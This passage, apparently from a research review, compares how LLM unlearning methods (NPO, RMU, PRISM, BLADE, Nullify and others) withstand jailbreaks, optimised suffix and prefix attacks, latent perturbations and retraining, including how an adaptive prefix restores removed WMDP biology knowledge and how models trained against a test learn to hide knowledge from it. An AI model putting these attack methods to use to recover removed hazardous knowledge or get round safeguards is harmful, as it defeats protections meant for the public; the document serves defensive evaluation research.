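A model should therefore resist a suffix if the suffix has only a small effect on the last few tokens before the answer, and if training perturbed those tokens too. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the prompt's tokens but not the answer's. Their training directly covers part of a suffix's effect only if the perturbed tokens include the markers between the question and the reply.

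This argument is based on how the models compute, and no published experiment seems to have tested it. Models can also generalise further than the bound guarantees. For example, chatbots trained against perturbed embeddings also resisted jailbreaks. But transfer may be weaker for unlearning, because a model has to forget each fact separately, while a chatbot can give the same refusal to every harmful request.

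### From latent perturbations to suffixes and retraining

Yuan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether robustness to activation attacks transfers to text attacks. Suffixes raised recall about half as much in their AdvNPO models as in plain NPO models. This suggests partial transfer, although plain NPO might have resisted the suffixes as well after longer training.

Yan and colleagues tested transfer in another direction, comparing PRISM with methods that included RMU with latent adversarial training. During unlearning, this method adds the worst perturbation it can find, up to length 2, to the activations at layer 7. The task was to forget the Harry Potter books, on which the original model scored 99.7 for copying and 45.9 for answering questions. Unlearning brought both scores down to 6 or less.

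Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned model on 100 texts sampled from the forget set. After 50 steps, its copying score was back at 93.9 and its question score at 49.3. Plain RMU, which is trained without an attacker, returned to 91.9 and 47.8. Training against latent perturbations gave no protection against retraining.

The argument about budgets predicts this failure. For fixed weights, the bound guarantees that the later layers will not turn a slightly shifted activation into the forgotten answer, but retraining changes those layers. In the two-number example, an attacker who can edit w does not need to move h.

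### PRISM under jailbreaks and retraining

PRISM trains against two attacks, one that shifts a probe's input and one that shifts the model's weights. Yan and colleagues also tested it on attacks it was not trained against, including three kinds of jailbreak for the biosecurity part of WMDP. Multi-turn attacks lead up to the request over several messages. Prefilling attacks supply the first 15 or 20 tokens of the model's reply. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve fluent jailbreak prompts, keeping and recombining those that work best.

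The table gives the percentage of replies that a language-model judge labelled harmful, for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. It also gives each model's score on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. The prefilling figures are for 15 tokens. DOOR combines NPO with refusal training.

| Method | MMLU | Multi-turn | Prefilling | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.8 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 17.8 |
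| Gradient ascent | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.0 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 23.0 | 21.9 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| NPO with weight search | 27.9 | 24.1 | 32.5 | 0.6 |
| NPO with retain loss | 32.1 | 32.6 | 40.0 | 10.2 |
| DOOR | 37.0 | 18.8 | 35.7 | 23.6 |
| PRISM | 26.2 | 19.6 | 29.3 | 0.0 |

Yan and colleagues write that PRISM has the lowest attack success rate on every attack, but DOOR does slightly better on multi-turn attacks. PRISM resists AutoDAN completely, but this doesn't show transfer, because plain NPO also scores zero and was trained without an attacker. On the other two attacks, PRISM leads plain NPO by two or three points and gradient ascent by about one. PRISM's search may add some robustness, but most of the robustness is there without it.

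These three methods also score close to chance on MMLU, and PRISM lost 15.6 points on it. A model that has lost this much general knowledge has less to reveal under any attack. NPO with a retain loss kept more general knowledge, and multi-turn and prefilling attacks worked on it more often than on the original model.

PRISM's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 48.9% to 25.1%, which suggests that it can no longer choose the right answers. Yet under prefilling, the judge still labelled 29% of its replies harmful. The model may retain knowledge that the multiple-choice questions miss, or the judge may count confident nonsense as harmful. The attack success rate measures whether the model complies with a request, and an unlearned model can comply without knowing anything useful.

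The retraining attack on the Harry Potter books measures memory more directly. The table gives scores after 100 steps, when the original model scored 99.7 on copying and 45.9 on questions.

| Method | Copying the books | Questions about the books |
|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | 17.6 | 33.8 |
| NPO with weight search | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| PRISM | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| PRISM without the weight search | 16.7 | 32.3 |
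| PRISM without the probe | 11.1 | 41.0 |

PRISM's weight search more than halves copying after retraining, but it doesn't help with questions about the books. On those, PRISM returns to 72% of the original score with the search and 70% without it. So even against the kind of attacker it simulates, the search protects the exact text of the books but not the facts in them.

The probe seems to help with both. This could be transfer from activations to weights, but a gap of eight points on the questions isn't strong evidence without repeated runs. The same ablation tests only retraining, so it doesn't show whether the probe helps against the jailbreaks it was meant for.

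### Why GCG failed on RMU

An attack can also fail on a model that still has the knowledge, and RMU is the clearest case. When Li, Pan and colleagues introduced WMDP, they ran GCG against an RMU model, and the model resisted the attack. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation.

RMU's forget loss is the squared distance between the activations h on forget-set text and a fixed target cu, where u is a random vector of length 1 and c sets its scale. Dang and colleagues assume that, once unlearning has worked, every token of a forget-set prompt has activations

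$$h = c\,u + \epsilon$$

with a small error ε. A GCG attacker needs the gradient of the loss 𝒥 with respect to each one-hot token vector e_i. The target cu is the same for every prompt, so it contributes nothing, and the chain rule leaves

$$\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{J} = \left(\frac{\partial \epsilon}{\partial e_i}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_h\mathcal{J}$$

If ε is close to zero for all tokens, this gradient is too. GCG ranks candidate swaps by the gradient, so its shortlist is then close to random. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a shortlist of 256 per position, a random shortlist has a 0.8% chance of including a given useful token.

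The derivation has a gap, because the gradient vanishes only if the error ε also changes slowly from one prompt to the next, and even a small ε can change quickly. Slow change is plausible after RMU, which pushes the activations on all forget-set text towards one point. Dang and colleagues also found that larger values of c aligned the activations almost exactly with u. But they did not run GCG themselves to check the conclusion, and cite the earlier experiment as support.

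A loss that is flat around the current prompt can still be low elsewhere. An RMU model adds noise to its activations when the text looks hazardous. If a prompt stops the model from recognising the topic, the activations return to normal and the answer may come back. The gradient at a prompt deep inside the flat region doesn't show where that region ends. This is usually called gradient masking, where the defence makes the attacker's gradient useless but leaves the weakness in place.

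### A prefix that worked

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses an adaptive attack, designed for RMU, that searches for a prefix instead of a suffix. Once an RMU model has processed the hazardous part of a question, the noise persists through the rest of the prompt, so a suffix comes too late to prevent it. A prefix comes before the question and can stop the model from recognising the topic. This is an instance of the left-to-right argument in which the defence acts at the question's own tokens.

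They also gave more weight to the loss on early tokens and built on a newer search method than GCG. The search used six WMDP biology questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model answered wrongly. They then placed the resulting prefix before each of the 1,273 biology questions and took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

The original model was Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Besides the models unlearned with RMU and with NPO plus a retain loss, Łucki and colleagues attacked one that they had trained to refuse hazardous questions. They trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method from which NPO derives. The last column of the table shows the share of the lost accuracy that the prefix restored.

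| Model | MMLU | Biology questions, no attack | Biology questions, with prefix | Lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 64.4 | Not tested | |
| RMU | 57.1 | 29.9 | 53.9 | 70% |
| NPO with retain loss | 52.1 | 29.5 | 46.0 | 47% |
| Refusal training | 49.7 | 27.9 | 49.0 | 58% |

The method that had resisted GCG lost the most to the stronger search. Attacks on the weights or activations also recovered much of the knowledge from the RMU model.

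The prefix can't have supplied the answers itself, although a soft prompt can. The search used only six questions, and memorising all of them would raise accuracy over 1,273 questions by less than half a point. The 24-point gain is also far too large to be chance.

Łucki and colleagues found, however, that an RMU model given the prefix would hold a normal conversation again but often gave wrong and overconfident answers. This fits the earlier finding that an optimised prefix helps an unlearned model much less when it has to write out its answer than when it picks a letter. The prefix shows that information about the right answers remained in the weights, but not that a user could get a useful explanation from the model.

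NPO resisted the prefix better than RMU did, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO. But NPO lost six points on MMLU, compared with one for RMU, so some of its extra resistance may come from more general damage, as with PRISM.

### How much a failed search tells us

Łucki and colleagues count unlearning as unsuccessful if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on data that has little to do with the forgotten knowledge. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that unlearning succeeded, because another method might still recover the accuracy.

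A failed search is stronger evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge if the search rarely misses knowledge that is still there. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is an even chance that the knowledge was removed. If the search would miss surviving knowledge 10% of the time, its failure raises the probability of removal to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. If it would miss surviving knowledge 90% of the time, as masked gradients might cause, the probability rises only to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%.

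A developer can estimate this miss rate by running the search on a model known to retain hidden knowledge. The published RMU model is a convenient choice because a good enough search can recover much of its knowledge, as the prefix demonstrates. If a search fails on RMU, its failure on another model should not count as evidence that the other unlearning method works.

Another check for gradient masking is to search for suffixes on the original model, whose gradients the defence has not changed, and try them on the unlearned model. For AdvNPO, suffixes found on the unlearned model appear to have worked better than those found on the original. If latent adversarial training had masked the gradients, the suffixes from the original model should have worked better. So masking probably doesn't explain AdvNPO's resistance to suffixes, although both searches used the same algorithm and put their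 tokens after the question.

LAU still needs to be tested against a learned prefix, because Yuan and colleagues tried only learned text that leaves the question's activations unchanged. AdvNPO may resist prefixes well, since its forget loss has no noise term and its training perturbs the activations that a prefix would change.

### Training against one's own test

Robustness to a test can also fail to carry over to the property the test was meant to measure. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Measure, Don't Optimize* with J-Access, a test for forgotten knowledge in a model's activations. They ask a question that points to a forgotten TOFU author without containing the answer, and keep only the cases where the model does not give the author's name. They then estimate which tokens the activations in the middle and later layers would lead the model to output. The knowledge counts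 as accessible if part of the name is among the ten strongest tokens at any of these layers. A score of 1 means the knowledge is as accessible as in the original model, and 0 means it is no more accessible than in the reference model.

They then added a penalty on this accessibility to the unlearning loss and did three training runs at each penalty weight. To see what had survived, they fine-tuned each unlearned model on some of the forgotten authors and tested it on others. They counted a fact as revived if recall was below half the original model's score before fine-tuning and at least half afterwards.

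| Weight on the penalty | J-Access | Utility | Facts revived by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 38.7% |

The penalty improved the J-Access score, but the facts came back more easily and the models became less useful. Song and colleagues conclude that training taught the models to hide knowledge from the test. A separate measure of deletion, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 at all three penalty weights. It would probably have dropped if the penalty had instead competed with the forget loss and made the models forget less.

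J-Access still has some value, since some models that reached a low score without the penalty did resist retraining. In one group of gradient-difference models, J-Access was 0.09 and retraining revived 2.5% of the facts. The score became a poor guide to resistance when models were trained to lower it.

This casts doubt on one piece of evidence for PRISM. Yan and colleagues measured how far the activations on forget-set text lie from a probe's boundary between harmless and harmful text. PRISM increased the median distance by 24.9% over the original model, and the 10th-percentile distance grew to about 4.1 times its original value. They use this to explain PRISM's robustness. But PRISM is trained to produce activations that a probe of this kind classifies as harmless, so the distance would grow whether or not the model had become harder to attack. A second probe, trained from scratch on the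 finished model, would be a fairer test.

The same applies to any defence. An AdvNPO model that withstands fresh latent perturbations at layer 4, or a PARS model that defeats fresh decoders, has passed the test closest to its own training. This shows that training worked as intended, but gives little evidence of how the model would fare against other kinds of attack.

### Which combinations have results

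The table shows results reported by the methods' developers and by others who compared the methods. Scores are not comparable between rows. A dash means that these sources report no result for that combination, though someone may have tested it elsewhere.

| Attacker in training | Suffixes | Soft prompts | Fluent text | Latent perturbations | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent perturbations (AdvNPO) | Recall rises about half as much as with plain NPO | – | 12% recall on hand-checked attack questions, against 35% for plain NPO | – | – |
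| Latent perturbations (RMU with latent training) | – | – | – | – | Copying returns to 94 in 50 steps |
| Latent perturbations (AGT-AO) | – | – | – | – | Slower recovery than RMU |
| Weight changes and a probe (PRISM) | – | – | Multi-turn attacks succeed 20% of the time and AutoDAN 0%, against 22% and 0% for plain NPO | – | Copying stays at 7, but questions return to 33 of 46 |
| Decoders (PARS) | Least leakage, but the search was weak | – | – | – | Less copying than NPO with weight search |
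| Suffixes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Soft prompts | – | – | – | – | – |
| Fluent rewrites | – | – | – | – | – |

Thirty-two of the 40 cells are empty. Nobody in these comparisons attacked a defended model with soft prompts, and the rows for text attackers are blank because developers have rarely trained models against them. The fluent-text results come from questions or jailbreaks that were not produced by a search like REBEL's.

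Even the available results don't measure transfer cleanly. AdvNPO and PRISM both damaged other knowledge more than some of the methods they were compared with, and none of these results includes a test of the same attack on a reference model.

### An experiment that would fill the table

TOFU is the natural setting because a reference model is easy to make. A developer would start from one model that has learned all 200 invented authors and make it forget 20 of them, using NPO with a retain loss. One version would train without an attacker. Four others would each train against a single kind of attack (latent perturbations, suffixes, soft prompts or fluent rewrites), with everything else the same. Another latent version would perturb the last tokens before the answer as well as the question's tokens, to test the argument about positions.

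Before any attack, the developer would have to bring all the versions to the same loss of utility, for example by mixing each model's weights with the original's until they all keep 90% of their recall on the remaining authors. Otherwise, the most damaged model would probably look the most robust. The attacks should run on the mixed models, because mixing may restore some of the forgotten facts or weaken the defence.

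Each model would then face every attacker family, with searches designed for its defence. Suffix and prefix searches would use both the original and the unlearned model, and would also try random swaps in case the gradients are useless. Yan and colleagues note that attackers who optimise against a probe can easily get around defences that rely on one, so a version of PRISM would need an attack that targets the probe. Each family would be judged by its strongest attack. The searches should first succeed against an RMU model that has unlearned the same authors, so that a later failure is evidence of robustness rather than of a weak search.

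The attacker would learn each prompt from half of the forgotten questions and use it to answer the other half, then swap the halves. This would give results for all 400 questions without testing any prompt on facts used to find it. A suffix search with 100 rounds of 512 candidates on 20 training questions would take about a million runs of the model, which is feasible for the small models that TOFU experiments often use.

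The same attacks, with the same number of tries, would run on the original and reference models. The earlier formula for R, the share of knowledge that survives unlearning, would then apply to every cell, as long as the reference model withstands each attack.

Small differences would remain hard to detect. If two models each recover about half of 400 answers, the gap between them has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only gaps of seven points or more could be told apart from chance. The true uncertainty is larger because the questions come in groups of 20 about the same author. Each version also needs several training runs.

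This experiment could refute the argument about positions. If the argument is right, a prefix should recover at least as much as a suffix against plain NPO, because it can also act through the question's own tokens. Training on perturbed question tokens should block much of that extra effect, and so weaken prefixes more than suffixes. Perturbing the last tokens before the answer as well should weaken both. If suffixes weaken as much as prefixes even when those last tokens are not perturbed, latent training transfers more broadly than its mechanism implies, and developers would have a better reason to rely on it.

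## Do methods that train without an attacker resist prompts as well?

LAU's inner search makes each training step take about 3.6 times as much computation, and nobody has shown that it protects against every kind of prompt. If a simpler change to training protected a model equally well, the search would not be worth the extra computation. Researchers have tried alternatives such as random noise, more varied questions, strict limits on damage to a model's other abilities, and models whose knowledge a developer can switch off.

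### Random noise

Yuan and colleagues found that even a random perturbation on forget-set text improved on plain NPO. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also uses random noise, but adds it on the retain side, to help an unlearned model keep answering harmless questions that contain a word from the forget set.

To test this, they took questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget set. On these altered questions, the original Zephyr model scored 59.8%. It scored 43.3% after unlearning with Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales its random target to the length of the original activations, and 29.4% after NPO with the KL divergence. Both unlearned models still scored about 56% on the unaltered exam.

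Dang and colleagues add a random vector to the frozen original model's layer 7 activations before the retain loss compares them with the activations of the model being trained. This requires no search or extra passes. The noise raised the score on the altered questions to 56.6% for Adaptive RMU and 48.0% for NPO, and hardly changed the scores on WMDP and the unaltered exam. They tried at least ten noise levels for each method and reported the best, so selection may explain part of the gain.

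It is unclear why the noise helps. For methods like RMU, the retain loss is a squared distance between the trained model's activations z and the original's z₀. If each step draws a new noise vector δ with d numbers, mean zero and variance ν, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\|z-(z_0+\delta)\|^2 = \|z-z_0\|^2 + d\,\nu$$

The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged and only makes individual steps more erratic. The paper's theory instead assumes that the trained model's own activations become noisy, which this loss does not teach. (For NPO, the noise passes through the later layers before the comparison, so this argument doesn't apply.)

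None of this trains the model to withhold forgotten answers, and Dang and colleagues write that their method does not truly erase knowledge. When they fine-tuned the unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 forget-set samples, the noise-trained models recovered the hazardous knowledge faster than the others. The noise protects ordinary users from odd failures, but it seems to help an attacker who retrains the model.

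### More ways of asking

Many unlearned models fail because their training covered too few ways of asking for a fact. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SUITE, a dataset of 25 facts on each of four topics. For the Challenger disaster, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question asks about the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle.

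Training uses only direct and reverse questions, so indirect questions test whether forgetting extends to a form the model wasn't trained on. Each question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the versions for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the ones for testing, so that a model can't pass by learning one writer's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any version. Some retain questions concern Challenger's earlier flights, and others use the word "Challenger" in another sense, as in Challenger Deep.

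The table shows results for the Challenger topic on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, after training on either SUITE or a version of LKF, an older set of questions. The PDU method uses an explicit constraint to limit the loss of retained knowledge.

| Method | Facts revealed, trained on LKF | Facts revealed, trained on SUITE | Retain score, LKF | Retain score, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1 | 51.1 |
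| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1 | 50.5 |

After NPO training on LKF, the model revealed only 4 of the 25 facts on direct questions but 23 on reverse questions. After NPO training on SUITE, it revealed none on reverse questions, which is unsurprising because SUITE trains on that form. Indirect questions are a better test because the models were not trained on them. They exposed only one more fact than direct questions did in the NPO model but 15 more in the RMU model, so forgetting spread to the untrained form with NPO but not with RMU.

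Peleg and colleagues propose JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse. It builds on JensUn, whose loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This measure has an upper limit, so the loss can't grow indefinitely as it does in gradient ascent. JensUn++ also adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training.

Its result of zero facts revealed is impressive but limited. With 25 facts, a true reveal rate of up to 11% would still give zero at least 5% of the time. The test also used only about 45 questions per fact, fixed in advance, whereas REBEL tries up to 4,220 rewrites and improves them as it goes.

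Even a single fixed example can undo much of a method's effect. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) restricts weight changes to directions that harmless questions from the same field barely use. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut compliance with direct harmful requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, a fall of 92%. When a harmless scientific example came before the request, compliance fell only from 37.4% to 15.8%, or 58%. These figures measure willingness to help more than knowledge.

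### Repairing the model in the inner loop

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, keep the two nested loops of adversarial training but leave out the attacker. Their inner loop repairs retained knowledge. At each round:

1. Make three fast updates that lower the prediction loss on the retain set.
2. Make one slower update that forgets, with a penalty if the retain loss on a new batch exceeds a budget ε.
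3. Adjust the strength of the penalty, λ. If the retain loss is over budget, raise λ in proportion to the excess. If it is under, lower λ, but at a tenth of the rate.

The forget loss is also unusual. For N tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V - H(p_t)\big)$$

where H(p_t) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction at position t, and τ is 0.7. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the loss reaches zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens. From then on, that token no longer affects the weights.

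The inner loop contributed little on the Harry Potter books, and the penalty that limits damage contributed much more. Removing the inner loop lowered the combined score for forgetting and retaining only from 0.823 to 0.819 in a single run, while removing the penalty lowered it to 0.233. On MUSE's news articles, where forgotten and retained texts are more alike, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that the inner loop improved results consistently across eight settings of the budget.

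Toufikuzzaman and colleagues attacked TOFU models with paraphrased and altered questions, two jailbreak templates and GCG suffixes. One template tells the model not to apologise, and the other tells it to begin with a confident promise of an answer. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the templates succeeded least often against BLADE for all three sizes of forget set. BLADE was also the most resistant to GCG when the task was to forget two authors, and about as resistant as PDU when it was to forget ten or 20.

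These results are encouraging but don't measure surviving knowledge well. The score for paraphrased and altered questions includes the model's general utility, so a method that damages the model scores badly even if the model leaks nothing. The jailbreak score counts a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L exceeds 0.5. With 20 authors to forget, a model that never learned them has an average ROUGE-L of 0.38 and BLADE scores 0.04, so BLADE can appear more robust than a model with nothing to reveal. The GCG result also needs a check for gradient masking, which may explain why RMU resisted GCG.

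BLADE is weak against retraining on the forgotten data. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues think BLADE moves the weights only just far enough to remove the answers, and they suggest adding an adversarial objective. The choice of attacker would matter, because training RMU against latent perturbations did not protect it from retraining.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, update only the layers where the forget gradient is large compared with the retain gradient, and they report less recovery under adversarial prompts. The method's advantage may lie more in preserving utility. Combined with gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method left more memorised text than the rival method SURE (2.96 against 2.08 on a ten-point scale) but kept more utility (2.42 against 1.98).

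### Switching the knowledge off

Other methods leave the forgotten knowledge in the weights and try to keep it from being used. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, never change the weights. For each prompt, they read the activation h at the last token of the user's text and add a correction to the activations of every prompt token at selected layers:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,M h$$

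The correction Mh is meant to be zero for questions the model should answer and to equal a fixed vector r for forgotten ones. The vector r is the average activation when the model gives the forgotten answer minus the average when it replies that it doesn't know. The strength α is negative, so the correction pushes the model towards saying it doesn't know. M is built so that the correction depends only on directions that activations from the questions to keep hardly use.

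In the two-number example used for LAU, the cathedral question has activations (0, 1) and the forgotten question about the King family has (0.8, 0.6). Only the first number separates them, so M uses only that one. It applies the full correction to the forgotten question and none to the cathedral question. A rewrite of the forgotten question that moves its activations to (0.2, 0.98) gets only a quarter of the correction.

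An attacker could search for such prompts. The correction depends on the last token of the user's text, which an attacker can choose by appending a suffix. If the suffix makes the activation resemble that of a harmless question, the correction vanishes and the original model answers. This may be difficult, because the model also needs to carry the question's subject to the end of the prompt to answer it. Measuring how difficult it is would require an attack adapted to the correction. Anyone who has the weights can leave the correction out, so Nullify suits models that users reach through a hosted service.

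*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) trains models so that specific texts can be removed later. In its billion-parameter Wikipedia model, every layer has 500 shared neurons that work on all texts and a pool of 8,000 others. Each of about six million articles activates its own random set of 100 neurons from the pool. Facts that appear in only one article tend to settle in that article's neurons, because other articles rarely disturb them there, while facts that many articles repeat settle in the shared neurons. To forget an article, the developer stops using that article's set of neurons.

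This closely matched retraining without the article. Facts unique to the article mostly disappeared, while facts shared with other articles survived. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds at similar rates. Ghosal and colleagues report that their model, when made to forget the Harry Potter books, resisted adversarial extraction and a retraining attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. This is plausible, since a prompt can't use neurons that the developer keeps switched off.

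The Wikipedia tests switched to the set of the most similar article without deleting any neurons. The forgotten facts remain in any published weights unless the developer sets the neurons to zero. Zeroing them would affect other articles, because each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles (6,000,000 × 100/8,000). With random sets of 100, deleting 55 articles would disable half the pool. The approach also requires training the model this way from the beginning, so it can't help with existing models.

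### Does an inner attacker do better?

None of the comparisons described here include both these methods and LAU or AGT-AO under the same attack, and their benchmarks, models and baselines also differ.

| Method | Main tests of forgetting | Models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAU | RWKU, MUSE | Llama 3 and 3.1 (8B), Llama 2 (7B) | Gradient ascent, NPO |
| AGT-AO | TOFU, WMDP | Llama 2 (7B) and others | SimNPO, RMU, latent adversarial training and others |
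| Random noise | WMDP | Zephyr and Mistral (7B), Llama 3 (8B) | The same methods without noise |
| JensUn++ | SUITE | Llama 3.2 (3B) and two others | Gradient difference, NPO, PDU, RMU, JensUn |
| BLADE | TOFU, MUSE, KnowUndo | Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Llama 2 (7B) | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, RMU, PDU, BLURNPO |
| Nullify | TOFU, MUSE | Llama 2 (7B), Qwen3 (8B) | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, LUNAR and others |
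| Natively unlearnable models | Wikipedia, Harry Potter | New 1B model | Gradient ascent, NPO, retraining |

Many of these studies include NPO or SimNPO, but the strength of these baselines varies too much between studies to use them to compare results. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used SimNPO to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 TOFU authors, as did the REBEL experiments. In the first study, the unlearned model still had a ROUGE-L of 0.73 on the forgotten answers, so it had hardly forgotten them. In the REBEL experiments, a judge found leaks on only 2% of plain questions. The judge was strict, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

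Comparisons within one study are safer because they change one thing at a time. On Llama 3, adding LAU's attacker to NPO cut recall on attack questions by about two-thirds but also damaged neighbour knowledge. In the Challenger experiment, replacing LKF with SUITE cut the share of facts revealed after NPO by seven-eighths and barely changed the retain score. These tests are too different to rank the two changes, and NPO started from a poor result on LKF because it was very weak on reverse questions. Still, they suggest that better training questions can greatly improve plain NPO without an inner search.

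Training with an attacker might still help after that. Yuan and colleagues trained LAU on passages about each person, not on questions in several forms, so part of its benefit may come from making up for narrow training data. If so, LAU should help much less on SUITE. If it helps as much there, the search for attack prompts finds weaknesses that varied questions miss.
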